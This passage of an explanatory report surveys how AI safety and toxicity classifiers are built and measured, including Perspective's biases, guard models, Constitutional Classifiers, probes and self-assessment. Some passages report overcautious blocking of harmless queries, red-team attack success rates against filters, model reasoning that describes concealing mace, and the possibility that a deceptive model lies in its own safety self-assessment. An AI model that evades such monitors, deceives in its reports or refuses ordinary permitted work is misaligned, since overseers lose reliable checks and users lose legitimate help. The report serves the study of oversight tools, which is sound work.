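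Suppose three of ten outputs are violating, and the classifier ranks them first, second and fifth by score. As the threshold drops, precision is 1/1 at the first violating output, 2/2 at the second and 3/5 at the third. Averaging these values, which gives 0.87, is a common way to calculate the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give roughly the share of violating outputs in the test set.

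| Category | AUPRC | Narrower categories | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.950 | Involving minors | 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.875 | Graphic | 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Intent; instructions | 0.826; 0.673 |
| Harassment | 0.832 | Threatening | 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | Threatening | 0.711 |
| Illicit advice | 0.747 | Violent | 0.725 |

Every narrower category has a lower AUPRC than the broader one. This may be partly because narrower categories are rarer, and precision falls as prevalence falls. OpenAI does not give the prevalence of each category in its test data, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap between 0.950 and 0.637 comes from harder cases. Like AUC, AUPRC does not show the error rates at a given threshold. OpenAI ran the tests when it released the model in September 2024, so they do not cover newer datasets.

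### Identity terms and dialect

Early versions of Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man", as Jigsaw reported in 2018. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains that most training comments containing terms for race, religion or gender were correctly labeled toxic, because abusive people use these words about their targets. The training data contained too few harmless uses, so the model learned to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

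The usual remedy is to add harmless examples to the training data. OpenAI generated sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", filling the blank with either a demographic group, which makes the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which doesn't. Adding 69,000 of these examples raised an earlier model's average AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. OpenAI says the method reduced the bias "to some degree".

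Dialect causes similar errors. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) gave a language model tweets to continue, some in African-American English and some in English associated with white speakers. They sampled 25 continuations per tweet, and at least one scored above 0.5 on Perspective for 72% of the tweets in African-American English and 59% of the others. Human raters saw almost no difference, with average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. They rated only 100 continuations of each kind, so the test could have missed a modest gap, but their ratings don't support the large gap in the automatic scores.

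Most of this evidence is old, since the studies that Hartmann and colleagues cite on over-flagging of LGBTQ+ content and African-American English date from 2018 to 2021. Lees and colleagues added balancing examples to the 2022 model's training data and found the model "reasonably unbiased" in their own tests. Researchers have found some related errors since then, and reported in 2024 that Perspective labels replies condemning hate as hateful. The direction of the bias is well established, but its current size is uncertain.

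### Implicit abuse and uneven treatment of languages

Toxicity classifiers also miss abuse that contains no abusive words. ToxiGen, a test set of machine-written statements about minority groups, has many examples. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Satishkumar, 2026) quotes one, a claim that most members of a group are poor because they don't value education. It is grammatical, calm and free of slurs, and a reader needs to know the stereotype to see what is wrong with it. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses this kind of hate. They also cite a 2025 study of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, where Perspective's F1 score was no higher than 0.33 at any threshold. Some of that failure comes from using a toxicity classifier to detect incivility, which is not the same as toxicity.

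So the same classifier can flag a gay man's account of his own life and pass a politely worded slander of gay people, and changing the threshold won't fix both errors.

Error rates also differ by language. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* describes a test in which a sentence introducing a personal story "as a gay man" scored 0.30 in English, 0.71 in German and 0.05 in French. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would have blocked only the German version. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues later found that Perspective still overrated the toxicity of German text. Classifiers can also underrate toxicity in languages other than English. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

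In tests by Lees and colleagues, the smaller 2022 model scored 0.977 out of 1 for English, 0.864 for Portuguese and 0.794 for Indonesian. Uneven training data is a likely cause of these differences. Where Jigsaw had few comments in a language, it machine-translated labeled English ones, and native speakers may not use the translated insults. An operator who serves several languages therefore needs error rates for each of them, and perhaps separate thresholds.

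### Negation and scores near the maximum

Inserting "not" before an insult often makes little difference to its toxicity score, as researchers first showed in 2017. Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) found in *Not-in-Perspective* that the problem had persisted. A comment on climate change that ended by calling anyone who disagreed an idiot scored 0.952, and it still scored 0.8 when they changed the ending to "you are not an idiot".

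Alexiou and Mertoguno inserted "not" before the most toxic words in 800 comments. Perspective gave only 0.3% of the altered comments a toxicity score below 0.5. That figure exaggerates the problem for ordinary text. Many of the altered sentences are unnatural, and some still contain other insults, but Alexiou and Mertoguno counted them all as harmless. A chatbot is more likely to write something like "you're not stupid for asking", which a filter could also wrongly block if it misses the negation.

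They also tried a repair that splits each comment into segments, replaces the score of each negated insult with one minus that score, and averages the segment scores, weighted by word count. This brought between 82% and 87% of the altered comments below the threshold. But the test contained only comments that the filter was supposed to pass, so a filter that flagged nothing would have scored 100%. We can therefore learn little from the result about how much real abuse the repair would let through.

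Operators can also misread high scores, because Detoxify compresses large differences near the top of its scale. It calculates an internal value ℓ that has no upper limit and converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−ℓ), so internal values of 3, 5 and 7 become 0.953, 0.993 and 0.999. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, had four language models continue 30,000 prompts each and scored the results with Detoxify. Of Mistral-Nemo's 300 highest-scoring outputs (the top 1%), about 42 (14%) scored above 0.9 and about 27 (9%) scored above 0.95, so raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 would remove only about 15 flags.

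Because of this crowding, Zhou's first statistical analysis wrongly suggested that the models produced extreme outputs unusually often. The pattern disappeared after Zhou converted each score *s* back with log(*s*/(1 − *s*)). The conversion keeps the outputs in the same order, so it can't correct a filter that ranks them badly, but it spreads out the highest scores, which makes it easier to choose a threshold among them.

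### An early test of filtering a model's output

Welbl and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, ran an early test of whether filtering makes a language model less toxic in the eyes of people as well as classifiers. Their model had 1.4 billion parameters and had learned from a large collection of web pages. They tried three methods, alone and together:

- **Filtering the training data.** They removed pages that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on Perspective and trained new models on the rest. The strictest setting left 22% of the pages.
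- **Filtering the output.** The model wrote up to four continuations of a prompt, stopping at the first that scored below 0.01 on a separate toxicity classifier. If none did, the system returned the one with the lowest score.
- **Steering.** A small classifier nudged the model away from toxic wording as it wrote.

They then sampled 25 continuations for each prompt and checked whether Perspective scored any of them above 0.5. Among toxic prompts, the share with at least one such continuation fell from 87% to 31% with the output filter alone, and to 8% with the strictest training filter added. Among harmless prompts, it fell from 44% to 5% and then to 1%.

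To check these results, Welbl and colleagues selected 300 continuations for each setting. Because high scores had become so rare, they oversampled high-scoring continuations and weighted the results to compensate. At least three people rated each continuation as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or not sure. The researchers dropped the "not sure" answers and calculated the share of the remaining answers that were "toxic" or "very toxic".

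Human raters also found the filtered models less toxic overall, and their average toxicity ratings fell largely along with Perspective's scores. But after strong filtering, most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 were false positives, which the raters did not consider toxic.

Low prevalence explains part of this divergence. A successful filter makes toxic outputs rarer, which lowers the precision of any later check. Filtering also removes the outputs that are easiest to recognize as toxic, so harmless text with words that mislead the classifier makes up a larger share of the outputs that still score high. In the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% of continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the automatic score further may only stop a model from mentioning gay people.

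Welbl and colleagues found that a model trained on their most strictly filtered data predicted text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. Its predictions worsened most for text about women and ethnic minorities and for African-American English. The output filter appeared to affect all groups about equally, but the researchers warn that their measure, the average prediction loss per token, can hardly detect bias in an output filter. If every draft has at least a probability ε of getting through, filtering can raise the loss on a text of *n* tokens by at most −(ln ε)/*n* per token. For ε = 0.25 and 100 tokens, the limit is 0.014, even if the classifier treats every mention of an actress as toxic. To find such bias, a developer has to look at which outputs the filter rejects.

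### How Perspective changed and why it is closing

Perspective was free, fast and easy to use, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that used or studied it. Of these, 18 critiqued the tool, 83 tested it or compared it with other classifiers, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure toxicity in online discussions, and 29 to filter training data. In the last three groups, any error in Perspective could become an error in the findings or the trained model.

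Jigsaw also retrained the model from time to time, often without telling users. It announced some updates in an online group but said it could not announce them all, and users had no way to keep an older version. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring old text. They mainly used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to provoke toxic continuations. In 2020, 21,744 of the openings scored above 0.5. In February 2023, only 11,676 did, a drop of 46%.

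The update also altered comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, ranked 37 language models by how often their continuations were toxic, with the least toxic first, but it had scored them at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the continuations in April 2023, about six months after HELM began, 13 models received new results and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd because its share of toxic continuations fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

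Research on reducing toxicity had the same problem. One method's average worst-case score fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when the same text was scored again months after a conference had accepted the paper. A researcher who compared a new method's new scores with an older method's published ones could have mistaken the effect of Jigsaw's update for progress.

A filter with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would have begun to pass many texts it used to flag, even if the operator had changed nothing. The newer version was not necessarily worse, since retraining may have removed false positives, but an error rate measured before such an update may no longer apply after it.

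Perspective API stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026 and will go offline at the end of the year. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate toxicity tool, and is not helping users move to other services. Researchers still relied on Perspective in its final year. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), for example, used it to grade seven models while acknowledging its reported biases. After the closure, nobody will be able to score old and new text with the same version, so Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets as a fixed reference.

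The replacements also have problems. The name of OpenAI's moderation model always points to the latest version, so its scores may also shift. Users can keep a fixed copy of Detoxify, but it has the biases of the Jigsaw data it was trained on. Hartmann and colleagues do not claim that Perspective was worse than its competitors. Jigsaw published more about its model than most companies do, which made the faults easier to find.

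### One classifier as both filter and judge

The 29 papers that filtered training data and the 61 that evaluated language models point to a further problem. If a developer uses Perspective both to remove toxic text from the training data and to evaluate the model trained on the rest, the score will almost certainly improve, because the developer selected the data by that same score.

If the same classifier filters a model's training data and then tests its output, the test misses both kinds of error. If the classifier wrongly flags harmless text about gay people, the filter removes that text, the model learns to write less of it, and the measured toxicity falls. Polite slander that the classifier misses stays in the training data, where the model learns to imitate it, and the classifier misses it again in the output. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks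 Marginalizing Minority Voices*, concluded that detoxification harms minority text because toxicity datasets contain accidental associations, such as a link between a group's name and abuse.

Welbl and colleagues saw the risk and used a different classifier for their output filter. The separation was incomplete because they still used Perspective both to filter the training data and to grade the results, and the second classifier was trained on comments that Jigsaw researchers had published. Only the human ratings were an independent check, and they revealed the false positives.

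More recent work has not always included that check. Surana and colleagues replicated DExperts, a method that steers a language model with two others, one trained on toxic comments from Jigsaw and the other on non-toxic comments from the same source. They scored the output with Perspective. At a threshold of 0.5, 100% of the continuations of ordinary prompts counted as safe, as did 98.5% of the continuations of prompts based on ToxiGen's implicit hate. The second figure is hard to trust because Perspective tends to miss implicit hate.

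If an operator blocks a live system's outputs with Detoxify and checks the passed ones with Perspective, both classifiers are likely to miss many of the same toxic outputs because they were trained on overlapping data. Their agreement is weak evidence that the passed outputs are acceptable until people have read a sample of them.

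## How safety classifiers judge an output against a policy

A polite response can still give detailed instructions for a crime, as *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) points out. A safety classifier therefore judges outputs against a policy, usually a list of harm categories with notes on what each one covers and allows. Some developers include the policy in the classifier's input every time, and others train the classifier on examples until it works without the policy in its input. The table compares four common designs.

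| Design | What goes in | What the model computes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model (Llama Guard, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard) | The conversation, often with a list of harm categories | The probability of each possible verdict | "Safe" or "unsafe", often with a category |
| Policy-reading model (gpt-oss-safeguard) | Any written policy and the text to judge | Step-by-step reasoning about the policy | A label and the reasoning |
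| Constitutional Classifier | The prompt and the answer so far | A harm score, updated as the answer grows | A score that can stop the answer partway |
| Self-assessment | The finished exchange and a short instruction | The answering model's own judgment | A flag, a type of harm, a review priority and a reason |

### Guard models that write "safe" or "unsafe"

Most guard models follow the pattern that Meta's Llama Guard set in 2023. Meta fine-tuned (further trained) an instruction-following language model on conversations with safety labels. An application fills in a template with the harm categories, the conversation and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the reply. The guard then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories it classifies as violated.

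*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser et al., 2026) describes WildGuard and Qwen3Guard as later guards that also write their verdicts as text. WildGuard's developers concentrated on adversarial prompts. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content that some policies allow and others forbid. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) points out that this label leaves a policy decision to the operator. Counting "controversial" as unsafe reduces misses but adds false positives, and counting it as safe does the reverse.

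A written verdict has no threshold to adjust, but an operator can recover a score from the probabilities behind it. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. If *u* is the logit for "unsafe" as the first token of the verdict and *v* is the logit for "safe", then

score = e^*u* / (e^*u* + e^*v*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*u* − *v*))

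If the guard gives "unsafe" a logit of 2 and "safe" a logit of 3, the score is 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. The guard would most likely answer "safe" if it wrote out a verdict, but a service with a threshold of 0.2 would flag the output. The score also takes little compute, because the guard doesn't need to generate any text.

A score of 0.27 does not necessarily mean that 27% of outputs with that score violate the policy. *A 4B model caught every bad answer* (Churchill, 2026) tested a small general-purpose model that screened answers for quality, using the probability of its one-word verdict as the score. The model rejected every bad answer and half the good ones, all with a probability of at least 0.95. This shows that a model can assign a very high probability to a wrong verdict, but the result is a poor guide to the error rates of dedicated guards because the test was small and the model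 had no special training for the task.

Operators can also adapt a guard to local rules by training it further. Chu and colleagues did this for Taiwan because the same prompt may deserve different labels in different Mandarin-speaking places, such as a prompt about same-sex marriage in Taiwan and Singapore. They put their policy in Llama Guard's template and trained an 8-billion-parameter version on 16,267 prompts, using one graphics card. Its F1 score rose by 0.289, and its false-positive rate was 94.9% lower than that of the strongest competing guard, which implies rates of about 0.2% and 3.9%. But the harmless examples were mostly texts that automatic classifiers had already scored as low-risk, so they probably included few hard cases. Chu and colleagues also removed the answers from their data, so the gains may not carry over to filtering outputs.

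Other safety classifiers return scores instead of a written verdict. GLiGuard, a model with only 0.3 billion parameters, reads the names of the harm categories along with the text and scores them all in one pass. Zaratiana and colleagues report that it processes up to 16 times as many texts per second as guards that write their verdicts. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that needs no policy in its input because it learned 14 harm categories in training. They kept only the first 18 layers of a 32-layer language model, because simple tests on each layer showed that violations were easier to detect there than at the end. Iris flags an item if any of its 14 scores reaches 0.5, so one wrongly high score is enough to cause a false positive.

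A jury of language models labeled much of Iris's training data under the policy. On a sample of responses, the jury's labels matched the majority label of three human annotators 83% of the time. A classifier that reproduced the jury's labels perfectly would therefore differ from the human majority on about one response in six.

### Models that read the policy and reason about it

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take a developer's policy and the text to be judged as input, and write out their reasoning before giving a label. When the rules change, as Anthropic's biology rules did, the developer can edit the policy instead of retraining the classifier. The developer can also choose how much reasoning the model does, though more reasoning takes more time and computation.

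OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested how well the models judged texts under several policies at once. The larger model labeled 46.3% of the texts correctly, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 52.2% for an internal OpenAI classifier. A text counted as correct only if the model's labels matched the reference labels on every policy, so these figures understate how often the models were right on a single policy. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get only 47% of the texts entirely right. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so readers can't calculate the error rate for a single policy from the 46.3% figure.

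OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads the policy directly, and it suggests training one for complex risks. The model's written reasoning can also include invented content that doesn't match the policy, so a human reviewer should check a flag against the policy itself rather than the model's account of it.

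Reasoning over every output is slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses smaller models to choose which content its internal classifier examines. In some cases, it runs the classifier while the user reads the answer and intervenes afterwards if necessary. This shortens the wait, but users may see a violating answer before the classifier finishes.

Setting a threshold is also harder when the model reasons before giving its verdict. The reasoning has usually determined the verdict by then, so the probability of "unsafe" tends to be close to 0 or 1. Ovalle and colleagues found this clustering in the reasoning models they tested. Many wrong flags score as high as correct ones, so a threshold high enough to remove the wrong flags also misses many violations.

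### Classifiers trained on examples written from rules

Developers have few real examples for training a classifier to recognize requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifier addresses this with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is and isn't allowed. For example, the rules permit help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. A language model uses the rules to write many example prompts and answers, both allowed and prohibited. Anthropic then fine-tunes a classifier on these examples so that it can score real conversations without being given the constitution each time.

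With this method, a company can generate new examples and retrain when its rules change. But a language model writes the examples, so they may differ from what people actually write. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) suggest that data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers. They also propose generating examples near the boundary between allowed and forbidden content to reduce false positives.

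A company can deliberately set the boundary so that the classifier also blocks some harmless requests. Anthropic calls this extra blocked area a safety margin and made it larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to a less capable model. The same question later received a normal answer.

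Anthropic's original system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the output. Because some people try to get forbidden content past a filter, Anthropic tests its classifiers by having people attack them (red-teaming). In its tests, the original classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. However, the output classifier was given only the answer to judge, which was a weakness.

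### Why an output may need its prompt

A classifier that sees only the output gives a sentence the same score whatever the user asked. "The second one works faster and has no taste" is a harmless reply to someone choosing between two sweeteners but a dangerous one to someone choosing between two poisons. Any threshold will either block the harmless reply or allow the dangerous one, because the information that separates them is in the prompt.

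The prompt can also make a harmful-looking output acceptable. For example, a user may want a translation of a threat they received so they can show it to the police. Judging the prompt and output together can therefore reduce false positives as well as misses. But it can also create a new kind of false positive, in which a harmful prompt leads the classifier to flag a refusal. Zaratiana and colleagues describe a rule meant to prevent this, which counts a response as safe whenever their model recognizes it as a refusal.

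Some systems still judge the output alone. In *ForeSight* (2026), for example, a language model judges the generated text without the user's prompt. This takes less computation and works for outputs that are harmful in any context, such as complete instructions for making a bomb.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of separate classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the output together with its prompt. Red-teamers attacked both designs with eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk success if an automated grader judged that, for more than five of the questions, it drew answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. There were 13 high-risk successes in 695,000 attempts against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, so the rate fell by more than half.

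The evidence for that improvement is thin because there were only two successes. If the designs were equally strong and every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the exchange classifier would do at least this well about a quarter of the time. It also used a larger model to judge outputs than the older design did, so some of the gain may have come from the model's size instead of the added context. The larger model was the main reason the exchange classifier needed 50% more computation.

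### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Most chatbots display an answer as the model writes it, so a filter that waited for the complete text would have to delay the answer or classify it after the user had read it. An exchange classifier instead checks the prompt on its own, then checks the answer in small batches of tokens, using all the text so far as context. If any check raises a flag, the answer is stopped.

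Checking every batch with a separate language model takes a lot of computation, so Cunningham and colleagues added a linear probe. A language model produces thousands of internal numbers, called activations, as it processes each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a logit, which the same formula as before converts to a harm score between 0 and 1. Since the model already computes the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

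Earlier work by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model being monitored.

Streaming makes training harder because each label describes a whole exchange, while the probe must score every token. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph on laboratory safety, and only one goes on to explain how to make a nerve agent. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a score of 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph, because half of the answers with that opening are labeled harmful. A filter with a threshold below 0.5 would then stop both answers before either contained anything dangerous.

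Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving most weight to the tokens that the probe finds most suspicious. If *z*ₜ is the logit at token *t*, averaged over the last few tokens, the weight of that token in training is

*w*ₜ = e^*z*ₜ / Σₖ e^*z*ₖ

If the logits at three points in a harmful answer are −4, −3 and 2, the weights are 0.002, 0.007 and 0.991. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, as long as it gives the dangerous part a high one. In a harmless answer, the same weighting heavily penalizes a high score at any point. This is appropriate because one such score would block everything after it.

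Averaging also protects against stray high scores. During training, the average covers 16 tokens. If one token has a logit of 10 and the other 15 have logits of −3, the average is −2.2, for a score of 0.10. Without averaging, that one token would score above 0.999 and stop the answer. In live use, the system keeps a running average that weights recent tokens more heavily, so it stores only one number between tokens.

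A classifier may flag an answer only after the user has seen something harmful. In their tests on stored attacks, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point, even near the end. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed. An operator can reduce the risk by holding back the most recent text until the classifier has checked it, which delays the answer slightly.

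Another approach, used in one of *ForeSight*'s comparison tests, is to have a language model predict from only the beginning of a reply whether the complete reply would be harmful. A correct prediction can stop a violating answer before the dangerous part appears, but this approach will also stop some answers that only start like harmful ones. Cunningham and colleagues designed their training to avoid that error.

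### Refusals and computing costs across the generations

Anthropic reports that the original Constitutional Classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. It says the new system refused 0.05% of queries on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the older design with separate classifiers and compared it with each step toward the new one:

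| System | Computation, relative to the rebuilt older design | High-risk successes per 1,000 attack attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

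In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the probe's and classifier's logits, giving the probe's slightly more weight. Most of the savings come from running the larger classifier so rarely.

How much the refusal rate improved depends on the baseline. The new rate of 0.05% is 87% lower than the original 0.38%, which is the comparison Anthropic highlights, and about a third lower than the rate of the rebuilt older design. The two intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the final one. The final system's clearest advantage is that it needs little compute. It also has the lowest rate of successful attacks, but that rate is based on a single success in about 198,000 attempts.

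Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the share of all queries that the system flagged, which is not quite a false-positive rate because some of those flags may have been correct. They measured it in a "shadow deployment", in which the classifier scored real traffic without blocking anything. The false-positive rate could be lower than 0.05%, but it can't be much higher, because very few users ask about weapons of mass destruction.

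An average over all traffic can also hide a much higher false positive rate for some users, such as chemists. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted their probe and their separate classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At that setting, the probe still flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

### Self-assessment by the model that answered

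In Anthropic's newest method, the model that wrote an answer also assesses the exchange. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's responses that prompts it to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation. The user sees neither the instruction nor the assessment.

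The method takes little extra computation because the intermediate results from processing the conversation are still in memory, so the model only has to read the instruction and write a few tokens. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), reports that the added computation is under 2%.

According to 凤凰网, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments, which Claude learned to imitate. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for correct formatting, the right flag and harm category, and priority scores close to the stronger model's. When Anthropic left all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud out of the training data, Claude still detected those harms almost as well. This suggests that it draws on a general understanding of harm rather than just memorized categories.

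On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, not with people, and that classifier is a prompted language model that makes mistakes.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 of 100,000 conversations violate the policy, and that the stronger classifier flags 700 of them along with 300 harmless ones. Self-assessment then flags 780 of the 1,000 conversations that the stronger classifier flagged. If those 780 include all 300 harmless ones, and self-assessment catches no violations elsewhere, it has caught 480 violations and its true sensitivity is 48%. If they include all 700 violations, and self-assessment also flags the 300 that the stronger classifier missed, its true sensitivity is 100%,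 although those 300 would count as false positives in the comparison. Only human labels could narrow this range.

A 1% false-positive rate would be too high for blocking answers on most services, since it is 20 times the share of queries that the newest Constitutional Classifier flags. Anthropic uses self-assessment to find conversations and accounts to review. According to 凤凰网, the system groups the flags by organization every night and sends the accounts with many serious flags to the safety team. In one investigation, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer. When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a real-time block, attacks still succeeded 54% of the time, down from 79%.

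Zhang and colleagues expect the assessments to improve as the models do, because the same model writes the answer and assesses it. 凤凰网 reports supporting results for four model sizes. At a 1% false-positive rate, the smallest model caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%. However, a student model can inherit its teacher's blind spots. Claude's self-assessments have also recorded actions that a user had not authorized, but a model that deceived the user in its answer could lie again in its assessment.

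## Measured error rates of safety classifiers on benchmarks and in live use

Researchers usually test safety classifiers on labeled datasets, most of which contain only prompts. An output filter has to judge answers, and most guard models judge answers less accurately than prompts, so a low error rate on prompts is weak evidence that the same model will make few errors on answers.

### Fourteen guard models on 79,331 prompts

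Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 open guard models on 79,331 English prompts, 54.7% of them unsafe. The table shows both error rates for eight of the models, with the false-positive rates calculated from the paper's recall and precision. (A chart in the paper implies higher false-positive rates for most models, but it conflicts with the paper's own precision and accuracy figures.)

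| Guard model | Parameters | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 4 billion | 16% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (NVIDIA) | 8 billion | 23% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 26% | 33% |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 8 billion | 31% | 25% |
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" counted as safe | 4 billion | 53% | 7% |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 2 billion | 55% | 12% |
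| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 67% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 75% | 7% |
| MetaHateBERT, a hate-speech classifier | 0.1 billion | 84% | 10% |

Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall because they consider misses more dangerous than false positives. Qwen3Guard comes first even though it flags nearly half of the acceptable prompts, and a model that flagged every prompt would rank higher. Qwen3Guard would have dropped to tenth if the researchers had counted its "controversial" label as safe.

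The labels are a bigger problem. About 85% of the prompts, including every acceptable one, come from RealToxicityPrompts and are labeled using Perspective scores. A text counts as unsafe if it scores above 0.5 on any of seven kinds of toxicity, so a "false positive" here is a disagreement with Perspective. Nearly four-fifths of the acceptable texts scored between 0.3 and 0.5, so they were borderline. On the acceptable texts that scored below 0.3, Qwen3Guard's false-positive rate was about 25%.

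The label threshold strongly affects measured precision and recall. When Harsh and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 0.7, the share of the collection labeled unsafe fell from 91% to 24%. Qwen3Guard's verdicts did not change, but its precision fell from 96.5% to 33.8% and its recall rose from 71% to 92%.

The labels probably also explain much of gpt-oss-safeguard's 75% miss rate, because a crude sentence fragment can be toxic without breaking a harm policy. The model missed 80% of the texts that Perspective scored as toxic, but only 17% and 19% of the items in two small sets of openly harmful requests.

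### Prompts, reasoning and final answers

In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts, final answers and the reasoning that some models write before they answer. In one example, a user asks how to hide mace from airport security. The model refuses in its final answer, but its reasoning describes ways to conceal the spray, which the user would see if the service displayed the reasoning.

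The test has 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The unsafe prompts, 57% of the total, come from the safety test set S-Eval, which disguises many requests with attack techniques. The rest are harmless prompts from WildChat. Four language models, two of them edited to suppress refusals, answered the prompts, and Wu and colleagues kept 5,000 complete examples. Of these, 46% had unsafe reasoning and 45% had unsafe final answers. Three other language models supplied the labels by majority vote, and people labeled only the items for which no model in the majority had quoted verifiable evidence.

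| Text judged | Mean F1 of 18 guards | Most balanced guard | Its miss rate | Its false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 75.8% | PolyGuard-8B | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| Reasoning | 66.3% | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 13.7% | 15.8% |
| Final answer | 70.5% | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 10.6% | 14.8% |

The mean scores are less impressive than they look because F1, which equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), rises with the share of unsafe items. A guard that flagged everything would have a recall of 100% and a precision equal to that share, giving an F1 of about 70% on the prompts and 62% on the final answers. Part of the gap between prompts and answers therefore comes from their different shares of unsafe items. Reasoning and final answers have almost the same share, so the four-point gap between them is better evidence that reasoning is harder to judge.

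Some guards lose much more accuracy than others when they classify responses instead of prompts. WildGuard's F1 fell from 86.4% to 69.9%, while the largest Qwen3Guard's fell only from 88.4% to 83.6%. A buyer therefore can't estimate a guard's accuracy on responses by subtracting a standard amount from its score on prompts. The right threshold may also differ. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports tests of its own guard that used a threshold of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses.

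Language models supplied the labels, so a guard model could score well by making the same mistakes they did. One of the three labeling models came from Alibaba, which also makes YuFeng-XGuard, so similar labeling tendencies may have raised YuFeng-XGuard's score.

A guard can also flag a text correctly without identifying the violation. Three of the guard families write explanations, which Wu and colleagues compared with the passages that the labeling models had quoted as evidence. The overlap, measured as token-level F1, never exceeded 15%. Paraphrasing may explain some of the low overlap, but the guards also made clear errors. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice and passed crude sexual material presented as comedy.

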